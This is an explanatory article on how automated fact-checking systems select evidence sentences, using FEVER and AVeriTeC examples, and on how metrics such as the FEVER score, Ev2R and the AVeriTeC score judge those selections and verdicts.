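# Evidence Extraction for Automated Fact Verification: How Sentences Are Selected and How Selection Errors Affect Verdicts

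## From a claim to a verdict

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge a statement against written evidence. It imitates the work of journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact, who look for sources, weigh them, compare them with what someone said and publish a ruling. Checking one claim can take a professional several hours, or days. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2022), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, trace the usual software design to a 2014 proposal by Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel, who split fact-checking into identifying claims to check, finding evidence and producing a verdict. That division still guides research, according to *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026).

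Evidence extraction starts with a claim to check and a large collection of documents, the evidence store, that may contain relevant information. Choosing which claims to check is a separate research field. A typical system works in three steps. Retrieval searches the store and returns a candidate pool of documents or passages. Sentence selection picks the few relevant sentences from that pool. A verifier, nearly always a neural network, takes the claim and the selected sentences as input and outputs a verdict.

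### The Rodney King claim

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the field's first large benchmark, includes an example that shows what must go right at each step. The claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, and the evidence comes from Wikipedia. One sentence, on the page about the 1992 Los Angeles riots, gives "Rodney King riots" as another name for them and places them in Los Angeles County. A sentence on the county's own page calls it the most populous in the country. The two sentences support the claim only when combined.

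In the baseline system that Thorne and colleagues built, retrieval would compare the claim with every page and return the five most similar. Both pages must be among the five, but the claim never mentions Los Angeles. The riots page shares a distinctive name with the claim, while the county page must outrank other pages about populous counties. Selection would then rank the sentences on the five pages by their similarity to the claim and keep the top five. The system would join these into one passage, and the verifier would compare the passage with the claim.

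If only the riots sentence is selected, the verifier has a place but no population ranking. The sensible verdict is then that the evidence is insufficient, even though Wikipedia supports the claim. Selection might also replace the county sentence with one about Cook County, Illinois, the second most populous county. That sentence is a distractor, meaning that it closely resembles the claim but doesn't help decide whether the claim is true.

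### Verdicts and entailment

FEVER has three verdict labels: supported, refuted and not enough information (NEI). Thorne and colleagues avoided "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is not the only source worth consulting. Guo and colleagues add that many systems never assess the evidence itself, so a verdict only describes how the claim relates to the stored evidence. If that evidence is wrong, a verdict that matches it can still be factually wrong.

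As a label on a claim, NEI means that nothing in the store supports or refutes the claim. A system may also output NEI only because it did not find the evidence or could not interpret it. The output is an abstention even when NEI is the wrong label, as it is for the Rodney King claim with one sentence missing.

The verifier's task comes from natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model receives two texts and predicts whether the first, if true, establishes the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither. In fact-checking, the selected evidence is the first text and the claim is the second, and the three outcomes become supported, refuted and NEI. NLI does not include the search for evidence. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2021) points out that an NLI model needs all its evidence up front. Finding that evidence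 can be hard because a false claim often lacks the information that would lead to its refutation. Thorne and colleagues give the example of a claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai. The sentence that refutes it describes Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island, but the only thing in the claim that points to Hawaii is the name "Kauai".

Skill at general NLI does not automatically transfer to fact verification. Thorne and colleagues gave a model trained on a standard NLI dataset the correct evidence for FEVER claims. It reached 38.54% accuracy, barely above the one-third expected from guessing. The same kind of model trained on FEVER reached 80.82% or 88.00%, depending on how they constructed the NEI training examples.

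Human annotators also do not always follow strict logic. Bekoulis and colleagues reproduce a FEVER claim that the character Rogue appears in Canadian comic books, which annotators marked as refuted by a sentence saying that she appears in American ones, although she could appear in both. Yet Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to mark "Shakira is Canadian" as NEI when the evidence says only that she is a Colombian singer, since people can hold two citizenships. The same reasoning would make the Rogue claim NEI. Some disagreements between a verifier and the dataset are over this distinction between refuted and NEI, which the annotators did not apply consistently.

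### Matching words and matching meanings

Both retrieval and selection need a measure of similarity between a claim and a text. The older measures count shared words. TF-IDF, which the FEVER baseline uses, gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a text and less weight the more texts contain it, so "riots" counts for far more than "the". BM25 is a refinement that also corrects for document length. These methods work well on names and numbers but badly on paraphrase. In one FEVER claim, the actress Claire Danes is "wedded to an actor from England". In the evidence, she is "married to actor Hugh Dancy", and his page calls him an English actor, so the only content word that the claim and evidence share is "actor".

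Dense retrieval addresses this problem with embeddings. A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and is trained to give texts with related meanings nearby vectors. The search then looks for the texts whose vectors are closest to the claim's.

Neither keyword search nor embedding-based search finds more of the relevant documents on every dataset. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, measured recall, the share of the relevant documents that a search returns, on several datasets. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims to check against research abstracts, a dense system found 73% of the relevant documents within its first five results and TF-IDF found 22%. On open-web claims, TF-IDF found 12.6% within five results and SANCTUARY, a system that also relies on embeddings, found 7.7%. They attribute the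 difference to the domain. But at twenty results both orders reverse. TF-IDF reaches 81% on SciFact against the dense system's 75%, and SANCTUARY overtakes TF-IDF on the open web. So part of the difference is how high each method ranks the relevant documents, which matters most when the next step reads only the top few. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* that at least four of the seven teams in a 2025 competition combined BM25, a keyword method, with embeddings.

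### FEVER and AVeriTeC

Annotators wrote the 185,445 claims in FEVER. They received sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and turned them into short claims, each about a single fact. They then altered the claims by paraphrasing or negating them, swapping one entity for another, or making them more general or more specific. They could also use the opening sentences of linked pages, which allowed claims that need evidence from more than one page. In a separate round, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled each claim and recorded the sentences that justified a supported or refuted label. These sentences are the reference evidence. Only 16.82% of claims need several sentences in combination, and 12.15% have evidence from more than one page, so the Rodney King claim is harder than most in the dataset.

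The design has several limitations. People on the project wrote the claims instead of collecting them from outside sources. The store covers only the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages from June 2017. No label covers sources that disagree, though Thorne and colleagues found two pages that gave Pakistan different GDP rankings. NEI claims have no reference evidence, so anyone training a verifier has to create some. Thorne and colleagues tried pairing these claims with random sentences and with sentences from the most similar page.

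Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) built *AVeriTeC* in response to datasets of this kind. Its 4,568 claims come from articles by 50 fact-checking organisations, and its evidence consists of questions with answers from the web. One annotator extracts the claim and adds whatever context it needs to stand alone. Another reconstructs the fact-checker's reasoning as questions, answers them from pages published before the claim, and chooses a verdict. A third gives a verdict after seeing only the claim and the answers. When the two verdicts differ, new annotators repeat the work, and if the verdicts differ again, the claim is dropped. About a quarter of the claims needed the second round.

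AVeriTeC adds a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for claims on which sources disagree and for claims that are technically true but mislead by omission. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of a politician's statement in November 2020 that the USA had reduced greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. Emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to about 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. A system that finds only the first two figures could reasonably label the claim "supported".

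AVeriTeC has different gaps. It covers only English text and excludes opinions, predictions and claims that depend on an image. Only 53% of the answers are extracts from a source. Annotators wrote another 26% in their own words, and most of the rest are yes or no, so there is often no single reference sentence for a system to select. The safeguard against evidence published after the claim is approximate because it relies on Google's estimates of publication dates. For the 2025 competition, the organisers supplied a store of about 1,000 web addresses per claim, some 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. They included the annotators' own sources, so the store is sure to contain relevant evidence, an assurance that working fact-checkers don't have when they search.

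The label balance also differs sharply between the two, as figures from Thorne and colleagues and from Akhtar and colleagues show:

| Share of claims (%) | Supported | Refuted | NEI | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, training set | 55.0 | 20.5 | 24.5 | no such label |
| AVeriTeC, training set | 27.6 | 56.8 | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| AVeriTeC, 2025 test set | 22.2 | 71.9 | 4.2 | 1.7 |

Journalists mostly check claims they suspect are false, so refuted claims are overrepresented. A program that always answers "refuted" would get the label right 71.9% of the time on the 2025 test set. Any result for claims with conflicting evidence is based on about 17 claims.

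### Why systems select sentences, and what newer ones do instead

Early systems selected sentences because their verifiers could handle little text. NLI models in 2018 typically compared a claim with a single sentence, and BERT, the language model that soon replaced them, could take in only 512 tokens at once. When Thorne and colleagues removed the selection step and gave their verifier the full text of the five retrieved pages, label accuracy fell from 52.09% to 41.57%. But selection also lost evidence. The five pages contained everything needed for 55.30% of the supported and refuted claims, while the five selected sentences did so for only 44.22%. Selection improved accuracy despite this loss, but the verifier handled long input poorly, so the result could differ with a better one.

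Selection also lets readers check the evidence themselves, which takes only a few seconds for two sentences about Los Angeles County. FEVER's scoring reflects this by giving a supported or refuted verdict full credit only when the evidence is correct. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) note in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* that professional fact-checkers want verifiable explanations that name the evidence behind the verdict. Guo and colleagues consider a bare list of evidence a weak justification because it does not explain how the system got from the sentences to the verdict.

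Large language models have weakened the first reason much more than the second. *A Systematic Survey of Claim Verification* (Zerong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 198 studies from January 2022 to March 2025. Of the 156 that built or evaluated systems, 144 predicted a verdict but only 68 had a step for selecting or ranking sentences. The survey excluded papers on open-domain checking, where the system has to find its own documents, so the proportion may differ there. It also found a shift from purpose-trained classifiers to prompting language models.

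Some systems still select sentences in a separate step. The baseline for the 2025 AVeriTeC competition uses BM25 to narrow the store to at most 5,000 sentences, then reranks up to 500 of them with a language model. Other systems merge selection with the verdict, an idea that predates language models. Bekoulis and colleagues describe FEVER systems with one network trained to do both. The 2025 winner, which Ullrich and Drchal describe in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), retrieves passages and uses a single model to write the questions, answers and verdict together.

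The runner-up rewrites evidence instead of selecting it. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, retrieve ten whole documents and have a model summarise each in a paragraph, then rewrite the summary as the answer to a question. For a claim about a letter from Sean Connery to Steve Jobs, the model writes that the letter was not genuine and came from a satirical article, and the verifier receives this answer rather than a sentence from the page. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) similarly defines evidence retrieval as to "find and summarize" information. Rewriting can make evidence easier to use, but unlike selection, it can also introduce statements that are not in the source.

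Agent-based systems do not follow a fixed order of steps. According to Usmanova and colleagues, FIRE requests another search when its verifier's confidence is too low. The agent in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) has up to eight rounds to choose among web search, two scholarly search tools and running code. Later searches can make up for a weak first one, but the model that gives the verdict also decides when to stop gathering evidence.

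Whether a separate selection step is still useful is open to debate, and a similar step has already reappeared after the reading stage. In the multi-role procedure that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, language models read a whole packet of passages and then quote the parts they rely on. A program checks that each quotation occurs in the passage, but it cannot check that the model interpreted the quotation correctly. Another model judges what the quotation establishes.

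## When evidence is sufficient and how a selection is scored

Whether evidence justifies a verdict depends on the selected sentences taken together. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that the album "Telos" is by a band that formed in New York City. In the numbered list of candidates, sentence 1 identifies "Telos" as an album by Forevermore, and sentence 3 gives Indianapolis as the place where the band formed. Sentence 5 conveys the same information as sentence 1, so a reader can refute the claim with sentences 1 and 3 or with 3 and 5.

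All three sentences are relevant, because each helps to decide the claim in some combination. A set of sentences is sufficient when it justifies a verdict without further information, and none of the three is sufficient alone. Sentences 1 and 3 are complementary, because each supplies a fact that the other lacks. Sentence 1 names the band but not the city, and sentence 3 gives the city but doesn't connect the band to the album. Together they form a minimal set, because removing either one leaves the claim undecided. Adding sentence 5 keeps the set sufficient but makes it redundant.

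Redundancy depends on what else is in the selection. Sentence 5 adds nothing to a selection that includes sentence 1, but is needed in one that doesn't. An irrelevant sentence doesn't help any selection. A selector that scores each sentence separately can filter out irrelevant ones, but it can't detect that sentence 5 repeats sentence 1.

A minimal set isn't always the smallest one. The annotation guidelines that Thorne and colleagues wrote for FEVER include the claim that George Washington was a soldier, born in 1732. According to the guidelines, the first sentence of his page is enough, but an annotator could also combine a sentence about his military command with one about his date of birth. As printed, however, the first sentence calls Washington a soldier but doesn't give his birth year. Perhaps the original gave his dates in brackets.

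Alt and colleagues also define sufficiency formally. Let *c* be the claim and *P* the sentences that a reader has seen. *P* is sufficient if it contains some subset *E* such that

*E* ⟹ *c*  or  *E* ⟹ not-*c*

A selection is sufficient if some of its sentences establish that the claim is true or that it is false. Adding sentences therefore never makes a sufficient selection insufficient, however much they confuse the verifier. Under this definition, a selection is also sufficient if one part supports the claim and another refutes it, although the reader then has no clear verdict. Alt and colleagues avoid this problem by using data without contradictory evidence, and they leave conflicts to future work. They also exclude NEI claims, which have no sufficient set.

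### Shakira, Beckham and the limits of the definition

FEVER's annotators used a looser standard than the strict entailment suggested by the arrow in the formula. They asked whether the selected sentences alone gave strong reason to believe that the claim was true or false. In one guideline example, the claim is that John McCain is a conservative. The evidence is that he was the Republican presidential nominee in 2008 and that American conservatism is the party's ideology. (The guidelines print "refuted by" above these sentences, evidently a slip for "supported by".) A party can nominate someone who doesn't share its ideology, so the sentences make the claim likely without entailing it.

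Refuting a claim often requires an unstated assumption. The "Telos" sentences refute the claim only if a band can form in just one place. FEVER's guidelines allow this kind of inference when only one answer is possible, as with a place of birth. A person can have more than one citizenship, so Thorne and colleagues did not consider "Colombian singer" enough to refute "Shakira is Canadian". They wanted stronger evidence, such as a sentence saying that she was denied Canadian citizenship. Likewise, under the guidelines, a page that introduces someone as an actor doesn't refute the claim that the person is a lawyer.

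This strictness was a response to a problem in the annotations. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples, only four had the wrong label. In most of the faulty examples, the label was right but the recorded evidence was insufficient. Annotators had to apply common sense without adding their own world knowledge, and the two are hard to tell apart. For example, someone who has never heard of dual citizenship would see nothing wrong with refuting the Shakira claim.

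Ambiguous names also make it hard to judge whether evidence is sufficient. For the claim "David Beckham was with United", an annotator might accept a sentence about Beckham's debut for Manchester United. That sentence is sufficient only if "United" means Manchester United and not one of the many other Uniteds on Wikipedia, such as United Airlines. FEVER's annotators knew which page the claim came from, so they could easily tell which United was meant. Thorne and colleagues argue that systems should use that information only in training and development. A system checking a new claim must therefore work out what the name refers to, or select another sentence that makes it clear.

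Recorded evidence sometimes depends on context that the annotators did not record. One sentence that supports "Frank Sinatra is a musician" begins "He is one of the best-selling music artists", and only the page title shows who "he" is. The guidelines let annotators use titles this way, but the data does not show when they did. A verifier that receives the sentence without its title has less evidence than the annotator had.

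### Precision, recall and the FEVER score

Automatic scoring replaces the question of what sentences establish with a comparison against the reference evidence. For each supported or refuted claim, FEVER's annotators recorded one or more sets of sentences, each meant to be minimal and sufficient. If those sets are *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on, a selection *S* is complete when at least one of them lies wholly inside it:

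*E*ᵢ ⊆ *S* for at least one *i*

The metrics build on this condition. A public copy of the scoring program, *scorer.py*, shows how they work in detail:

- **Precision** is the share of selected sentences that appear in any annotated set.
- **Recall** is 1 for a claim if the selection is complete and 0 otherwise. Over a dataset, it is the share of supported and refuted claims with complete evidence.
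- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The program averages precision and recall over the supported and refuted claims before combining them.
- **The FEVER score** is the share of all claims with the correct label and, for supported and refuted claims, complete evidence. By default, only the first five selected sentences count.

Suppose that annotators recorded two sets for the "Telos" claim, sentences 1 and 3 and sentences 3 and 5. A system selects sentences 1, 2 and 3, of which sentence 2 is irrelevant, and correctly answers "refuted". Two of its three sentences appear in an annotated set, so precision is 2/3, or 0.67. The selection contains the whole of the first set, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × 0.67 × 1 ÷ 1.67, or 0.80. The label is correct and the evidence complete, so the claim earns the full FEVER point. Other selections with the same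 verdict would score as follows:

| Selected sentences | Precision | Recall | F1 | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1, 5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The selection of sentences 1 and 5 shows why recall is based on whole sets. If the program counted individual annotated sentences, this selection would have a recall of two out of three, the same as sentences 1 and 3, even though it leaves out where the band formed. The last row has perfect precision only because the program gives that score to any empty selection.

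The FEVER score does not penalize irrelevant sentences as long as the complete evidence set is among the first five. This is suitable when the verifier handles distractors well, but a person reading the evidence may find the extra sentences unhelpful. The score also checks only whether the system returned the annotated sentences, not whether the verifier relied on them.

### The 2018 competition

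*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports how 23 teams scored on these metrics. The models are long outdated, but the results still show how to read evidence scores. The last column below, calculated from recall, gives the highest score each system could reach with a perfect verifier. This is 1/3 + 2/3 × recall, because a third of the test claims were NEI and needed no evidence.

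| Entry (%) | Precision | Recall | Label accuracy | FEVER score | Highest possible FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC-NLP (1st) | 42.27 | 70.91 | 68.21 | 64.21 | 80.6 |
| Athene (3rd) | 23.61 | 85.19 | 65.46 | 61.58 | 90.1 |
| Papelo (4th) | 92.18 | 50.02 | 61.08 | 57.36 | 66.7 |
| Withdrawn team (18th) | 23.75 | 86.07 | 33.33 | 28.67 | 90.7 |
| FEVER baseline (20th) | 11.28 | 47.87 | 48.84 | 27.45 | 65.2 |
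| University of Arizona (24th) | 11.28 | 47.87 | 36.94 | 19.00 | 65.2 |

Athene finished four points ahead of Papelo with 35 points more recall, while UNC-NLP beat Athene with 14 points less recall but 19 points more precision. These comparisons don't show whether recall or precision matters more in sentence selection, because the teams also differed in how they searched for documents and reached verdicts. For example, UNC-NLP matched keywords against page titles and ranked pages partly by how often people viewed them, while Athene sent noun phrases from the claim to Wikipedia's search.

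Their verifiers also differed. UNC-NLP's processed all the evidence as one text, along with the selector's similarity scores, while Athene's processed each sentence separately with the claim and then combined the results. In their report on the competition, Thorne and colleagues note that such differences in the earlier steps make it difficult to judge what any verifier contributed. Comparing selectors by their systems' verdicts is difficult for the same reason, since the verifiers differ too.

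The evidence scores may not describe the sentences the verifier received. Two teams, UCL Machine Reading Group and Directed Acyclic Graph, discarded inconsistent evidence after classifying it, so their verdicts influenced their evidence scores. Papelo's very high precision could have a similar explanation. If the system returned no sentences whenever it answered NEI, the rule for empty selections would raise its precision while its recall fell. The published results don't show whether Papelo did this.

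Three of the weaker entries are more informative. The baseline and the University of Arizona have identical evidence scores, so they almost certainly used the same sentences. The 8.45-point difference between their FEVER scores must therefore come from the verifier. The withdrawn team had the highest recall in the competition but a label accuracy of exactly 33.33%, which is what a system would get by giving every claim the same verdict. Its FEVER score also fits, since 86% of 33.33 is 28.7. The team never described its system, but its verifier evidently made little use of some of the best evidence in the competition.

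Without selecting any sentences, a system that answered NEI to every claim would have scored 33.33%, more than nine of the 24 entries in the full results, including the baseline.

### When the annotators missed evidence

All these scores are computed as if the reference evidence were complete. To check this, Thorne and colleagues gave 1% of FEVER's claims to expert annotators, who searched all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence, with no suggested time limit. The ordinary annotators, who were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim, reached 95.42% precision and 72.36% recall against the experts, meaning that the experts agreed with nearly all their choices but found many sentences the ordinary annotators had not recorded.

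Some of these omissions were deliberate, because the guidelines told annotators to select only the first of several equally good entries, such as films in a list. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them about individual films. The rule is sensible for recording one sufficient set, but it makes the data unreliable for scoring other choices. A system that supports the claim with an unrecorded film gets zero for precision, recall and the FEVER score, even though its evidence and verdict are correct.

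For supported and refuted claims, an evidence set missing from the annotations can only lower a system's FEVER score. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 of their baseline's predictions that had been scored as wrong because of the label or the evidence. In 210 of them (21.85%), the system had found valid evidence that the annotations lacked. Some of those 210 also had the wrong label, so adding the missing evidence to the annotations would not correct them all.

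NEI labels are even more fragile, because a single overlooked sentence can prove one wrong. After the 2018 competition, volunteers reviewed evidence that the systems had returned for 618 claims. They found 308 new evidence sets for supported and refuted claims, 280 of which were single sentences, and 87 NEI claims that should have been labelled supported or refuted. The reviewers were more likely to see claims that many systems had got wrong, so such errors are probably less common across the whole test set.

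Complete annotation is more realistic when there are fewer candidate sentences. Alt and colleagues checked random samples of their benchmark, which draws on FEVER and two other datasets, and judged the annotated sets exhaustive. Each of their FEVER claims came with only about 13 candidate sentences, whereas the experts had all of Wikipedia to draw on.

### Comparing facts instead of sentences

Exact sentence matching does not work on the open web, because many pages can report the same fact in different words. The first AVeriTeC competition, in 2024, instead scored evidence with a method based on METEOR, which measures word overlap. This method can miss useful evidence that shares few words with the reference answer. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of two answers about drinking in South Africa, one ranking the country ninth of 53 in Africa and the other giving average consumption as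 7.1 litres per person. Either could help establish how much South Africans drink compared with other nations, but the two have few words in common. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* reports that participants could also raise their evidence scores by submitting duplicate evidence.

The replacement was Ev2R, which Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, in *Ev2R*, describe as a combination of two tests. In the first, a language model splits both the retrieved evidence and the reference evidence into atomic facts, which are short statements that it can check one by one. It then looks for each fact in the other set:

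- precision = retrieved facts that the reference evidence supports ÷ all retrieved facts
- recall = reference facts that the retrieved evidence supports ÷ all reference facts

The second test doesn't look at the reference evidence at all. A separate model reads the claim with the retrieved evidence and estimates the probability of the correct verdict. The final score gives the two tests equal weight:

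Ev2R = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × probability of the correct verdict

One of their examples shows why they added the second test. The claim is that Nigeria receives the fifth-largest sum of money from its citizens abroad. The reference evidence ranks Nigeria seventh, and the retrieved evidence ranks it sixth, so both refute the claim but contradict each other. If F1 were 0 and the second model gave "refuted" a probability of 0.9, the retrieved evidence would still score 0.45.

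Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos compared Ev2R scores with 278 human ratings of evidence from the 2024 competition. With GPT-4o as the judge, Ev2R's scores had a correlation of 0.50 with ratings of whether the evidence led to the same verdict as the reference. The correlation was 0.15 for METEOR and slightly below zero for Hungarian METEOR, the variant from that competition. For ratings of how much of the reference evidence the system had covered, the correlation was 0.32 for Ev2R and 0.23 for METEOR.

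This is a clear improvement, but most of the agreement about verdicts comes from the verdict model, which reached 0.49 alone. Atomic-fact recall, the other half of the method, reached 0.31 alone. This gap is unsurprising because the verdict model and the human raters had almost the same task.

Akhtar and colleagues also altered the evidence to see how the scores would change. Adding redundant sentences lowered METEOR by 26% but barely affected Ev2R's recall. Removing a large part of the evidence cut Ev2R's recall by 59.5%, as it should. Shuffling the evidence at random cut it by only 6%, compared with a 90% drop for ROUGE, which, like METEOR, measures word overlap. The paper classes shuffling as a change of meaning, for which scores ought to drop, so Ev2R's small change is a failure in this test, even though the paper presents Ev2R's small changes as robustness.

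### The AVeriTeC score

The 2025 competition adopted only part of Ev2R. A system earned a point for a claim if its verdict was correct and its atomic-fact recall was above 0.5. The organisers left out precision so that useful background information would not count against a system. They also considered only the first ten pieces of evidence, to avoid rewarding systems for submitting more. The AVeriTeC score is the share of claims that earn a point, and the winning system scored 33.17%.

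Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos had added the verdict model to Ev2R to protect valid evidence that differs from the reference, and leaving it out removed that protection. In the Nigeria example, if the ranking were the only reference fact, recall would be 0 and a correct verdict would earn nothing. This may partly explain why systems did so badly on numerical claims, where the winner scored 0.17, compared with 0.40 on claims about events and properties. Akhtar and colleagues think the new metric probably contributed to the wider gap between numerical and other claims in 2025.

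Recall above 0.5 does not mean that the evidence is sufficient. The claim about falling US greenhouse gas emissions has three reference answers: the total for 2007, the lower total for 2017 and the rise in 2018 that makes the claim misleading. If the judge counts each answer as one fact, a system with only the first two has a recall of 0.67 and passes without the decisive fact. To earn the point, it would still need the label "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which nothing in its evidence suggests. But the annotators' third answer has two sentences, one stating that emissions rose sharply and one estimating the increase. If the judge counts those as two facts, recall is exactly 0.5 and the same evidence fails.

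Human evaluation in 2025 suggests that the automatic evidence score should be read cautiously. Raters from six of the seven teams and two volunteers produced 198 usable ratings. They found 79% of the evidence mostly or very relevant to the claim, but 41% covered little or none of the reference evidence. Low coverage can mean that a system missed something important or that it found different evidence for the same verdict. The automatic score correlated with the ratings at about 0.40 for coverage and 0.24 for relevance. Both correlations had been close to zero with the 2024 method.

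The automatic score was sometimes too high and sometimes too low. One piece of evidence scored highly because its wording was similar to the reference answer, even though its numbers contradicted it. Another received top marks from the human rater but a low automatic score, apparently because its length and wording differed from the reference answer.

Changing the metric can also change the ranking. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* reports that its system rose from third in 2024 to first in 2025 without major changes, and attributes part of the rise to the new scoring method. Scores from the two years are therefore not comparable, even for the same system.

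### Counting how much a reader has to read

Precision and recall both assume that a system returns a fixed selection. Alt and colleagues propose ranking all the candidate sentences instead and letting readers stop when they have seen enough. The observed rank is the number of sentences someone must read, from the top, before the evidence is sufficient. The ideal rank is the number needed with the best possible order. For each claim, the score is

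1 ÷ (observed rank − ideal rank + 1)

In the "Telos" example, a reader who goes through the sentences in numerical order has enough evidence after sentence 3, so the observed rank is 3. In the best order, two sentences would be enough, so the ideal rank is 2. The score is 1 ÷ (3 − 2 + 1), or 0.5. A perfect order scores 1 whether the claim needs one sentence or four, which makes easy and difficult claims comparable. Each additional unnecessary sentence lowers the score by less than the one before, from 0.5 for the first to about 0.03 for the fifth.

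The average of this score over a dataset is a version of mean reciprocal rank, a common metric for search engines. Alt and colleagues also report a stricter success rate, the share of claims for which the evidence is sufficient at the ideal rank. Both measures treat redundant and irrelevant sentences alike, since either kind delays the reader. Gaps in the annotations also affect both measures, because evidence counts as sufficient only once a complete annotated set has appeared.

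A small user study tested whether people stop at that point. Five computer science students judged 100 claims, using either a ranked list they could read one sentence at a time or a fixed selection made by a language model. With the ranked list, they read 2.48 sentences on average, compared with an annotated minimum of 1.88, and reached the right verdict 94% of the time. With the fixed selection, they read 3.85 sentences and were right 74% of the time.

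Most of the difference came from claims the students could not decide, which made up 23% of cases with the fixed selection and 5% with the ranked list. Alt and colleagues take this as a sign that the fixed selections were often insufficient. But only students with the ranked list could ask for another sentence, so the study does not separate the benefit of a better order from the benefit of access to more evidence.

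## How systems choose the sentences

GPT-4o, the language model behind the ranked lists in that study, chose each sentence in light of the ones it had already picked. Many selectors work with less information. They score each sentence against the claim alone, which is often enough when one sentence settles the matter but not when several have to be combined. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, illustrate the difficulty with an invented claim, "The founder of Acme was born in France". Deciding it takes three passages:

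- **Founder passage:** Mira founded Acme.
- **Birthplace passage:** Mira was born in Alder.
- **Country passage:** Alder is a city in France.

The claim mentions neither Mira nor Alder. It shares the name "Acme" with the founder passage, but only "born" with the birthplace passage and only "France" with the country passage. Someone who hadn't read the founder and birthplace passages would have no reason to think that a sentence about Alder mattered.

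### Cutting pages into units

When a sentence is taken out of its page, it can be unclear who or what it is about, as with the FEVER sentence about Frank Sinatra that begins with "He". *Team Papelo* (Malon, 2019) describes how Papelo, the system that came fourth in the 2018 FEVER competition, put the page title in brackets before each sentence. Using software to work out what the pronouns refer to would have taken longer and introduced errors. Adding the titles raised the accuracy on claims of ESIM, a neural NLI model of the time, from 51.7% to 63.9%.

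Papelo used its NLI model to select evidence as well as to predict verdicts. The model classified each candidate sentence separately, and the system submitted only sentences whose class matched its final verdict. This helps explain its 92% evidence precision in the competition.

Titles also make sentences easier to find. When Malon added them before TF-IDF matching, the share of claims with their evidence among the five selected sentences rose from 66.1% to 68.3%. Looking up extra pages whose titles matched names in the claim raised it to 80.8%, so the choice of pages mattered far more. (These shares count NEI claims as successes and leave out claims that need several sentences.)

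Longer units of text keep more context but take up more of the verifier's input. Pavlíček and colleagues split Wikipedia into passages of two consecutive sentences. Yoon and colleagues compared several units on AVeriTeC, measuring recall of the reference facts with Ev2R. Ten sentences scored 0.374, ten three-sentence chunks 0.413 and ten whole documents 0.522. But ten documents contain far more text than ten sentences, so the result doesn't show which unit is best for a verifier whose input is limited to a fixed length.

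### Word matching, embeddings and combined rankings

The BM25 search that Pavlíček and colleagues use removes common words from the claim and returns any passage that contains at least one of the remaining words. All three evidence passages for the Acme claim meet this condition, so the search would find them all in a store that held nothing else. In a large store, the founder passage should still rank near the top because "Acme" is rare. But any sentence about a person born in France contains both "born" and "France", and thousands of such sentences would outrank the birthplace and country passages.

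Embeddings could match "founder" with a sentence about someone who set up a company. Usmanova and colleagues argue that scientific evidence in particular requires matching beyond shared words, and that informal social-media claims share even less vocabulary with it. But the Acme passages aren't paraphrases of the claim. The country passage gives a town's location, and a sentence about another French-born founder is closer in meaning to the claim.

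Many systems combine the two methods. Their scores are on different scales, so Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, first rescale both to run from 0 to 1 and then take a weighted average:

score = α × embedding similarity + (1 − α) × BM25 score

They tried different weights on 166 SciFact claims, each with a known source document, and chose α = 0.9. That setting ranked an annotated sentence first for 56.0% of claims, compared with 48.8% for BM25 alone and 55.4% for embeddings alone. However, their verifiers read the top five sentences, and equal weights placed at least one annotated sentence in the top five slightly more often. They did so for 95.2% of claims, compared with 94.0% for α = 0.9, a difference of two claims.

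Reciprocal-rank fusion avoids the problem of scales by using only the position of a passage in each ranking. In the version that Pavlíček and colleagues use, the top passage has rank 0, and each passage receives the sum

Σ 1 ÷ (60 + rank)

over the rankings in which it appears. Suppose that the founder passage comes first in the BM25 ranking and fifth in the embedding ranking. Its score is 1/60 + 1/64, or 0.032. A distractor about another French-born founder that comes tenth in both scores 2/69, or 0.029. If the country passage comes thirtieth for BM25 and doesn't appear in the embedding ranking, it scores 1/89, or 0.011.

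The constant 60 makes the difference between neighbouring ranks small, so appearing in both rankings counts for more than a high place in one. If each ranking stops at 40 passages, even a passage that comes last in both (2/99, or 0.020) scores higher than one that comes first in only one (1/60, or 0.017). Fusion therefore favours passages that resemble the claim in both wording and meaning, and the country passage doesn't resemble it very closely in either.

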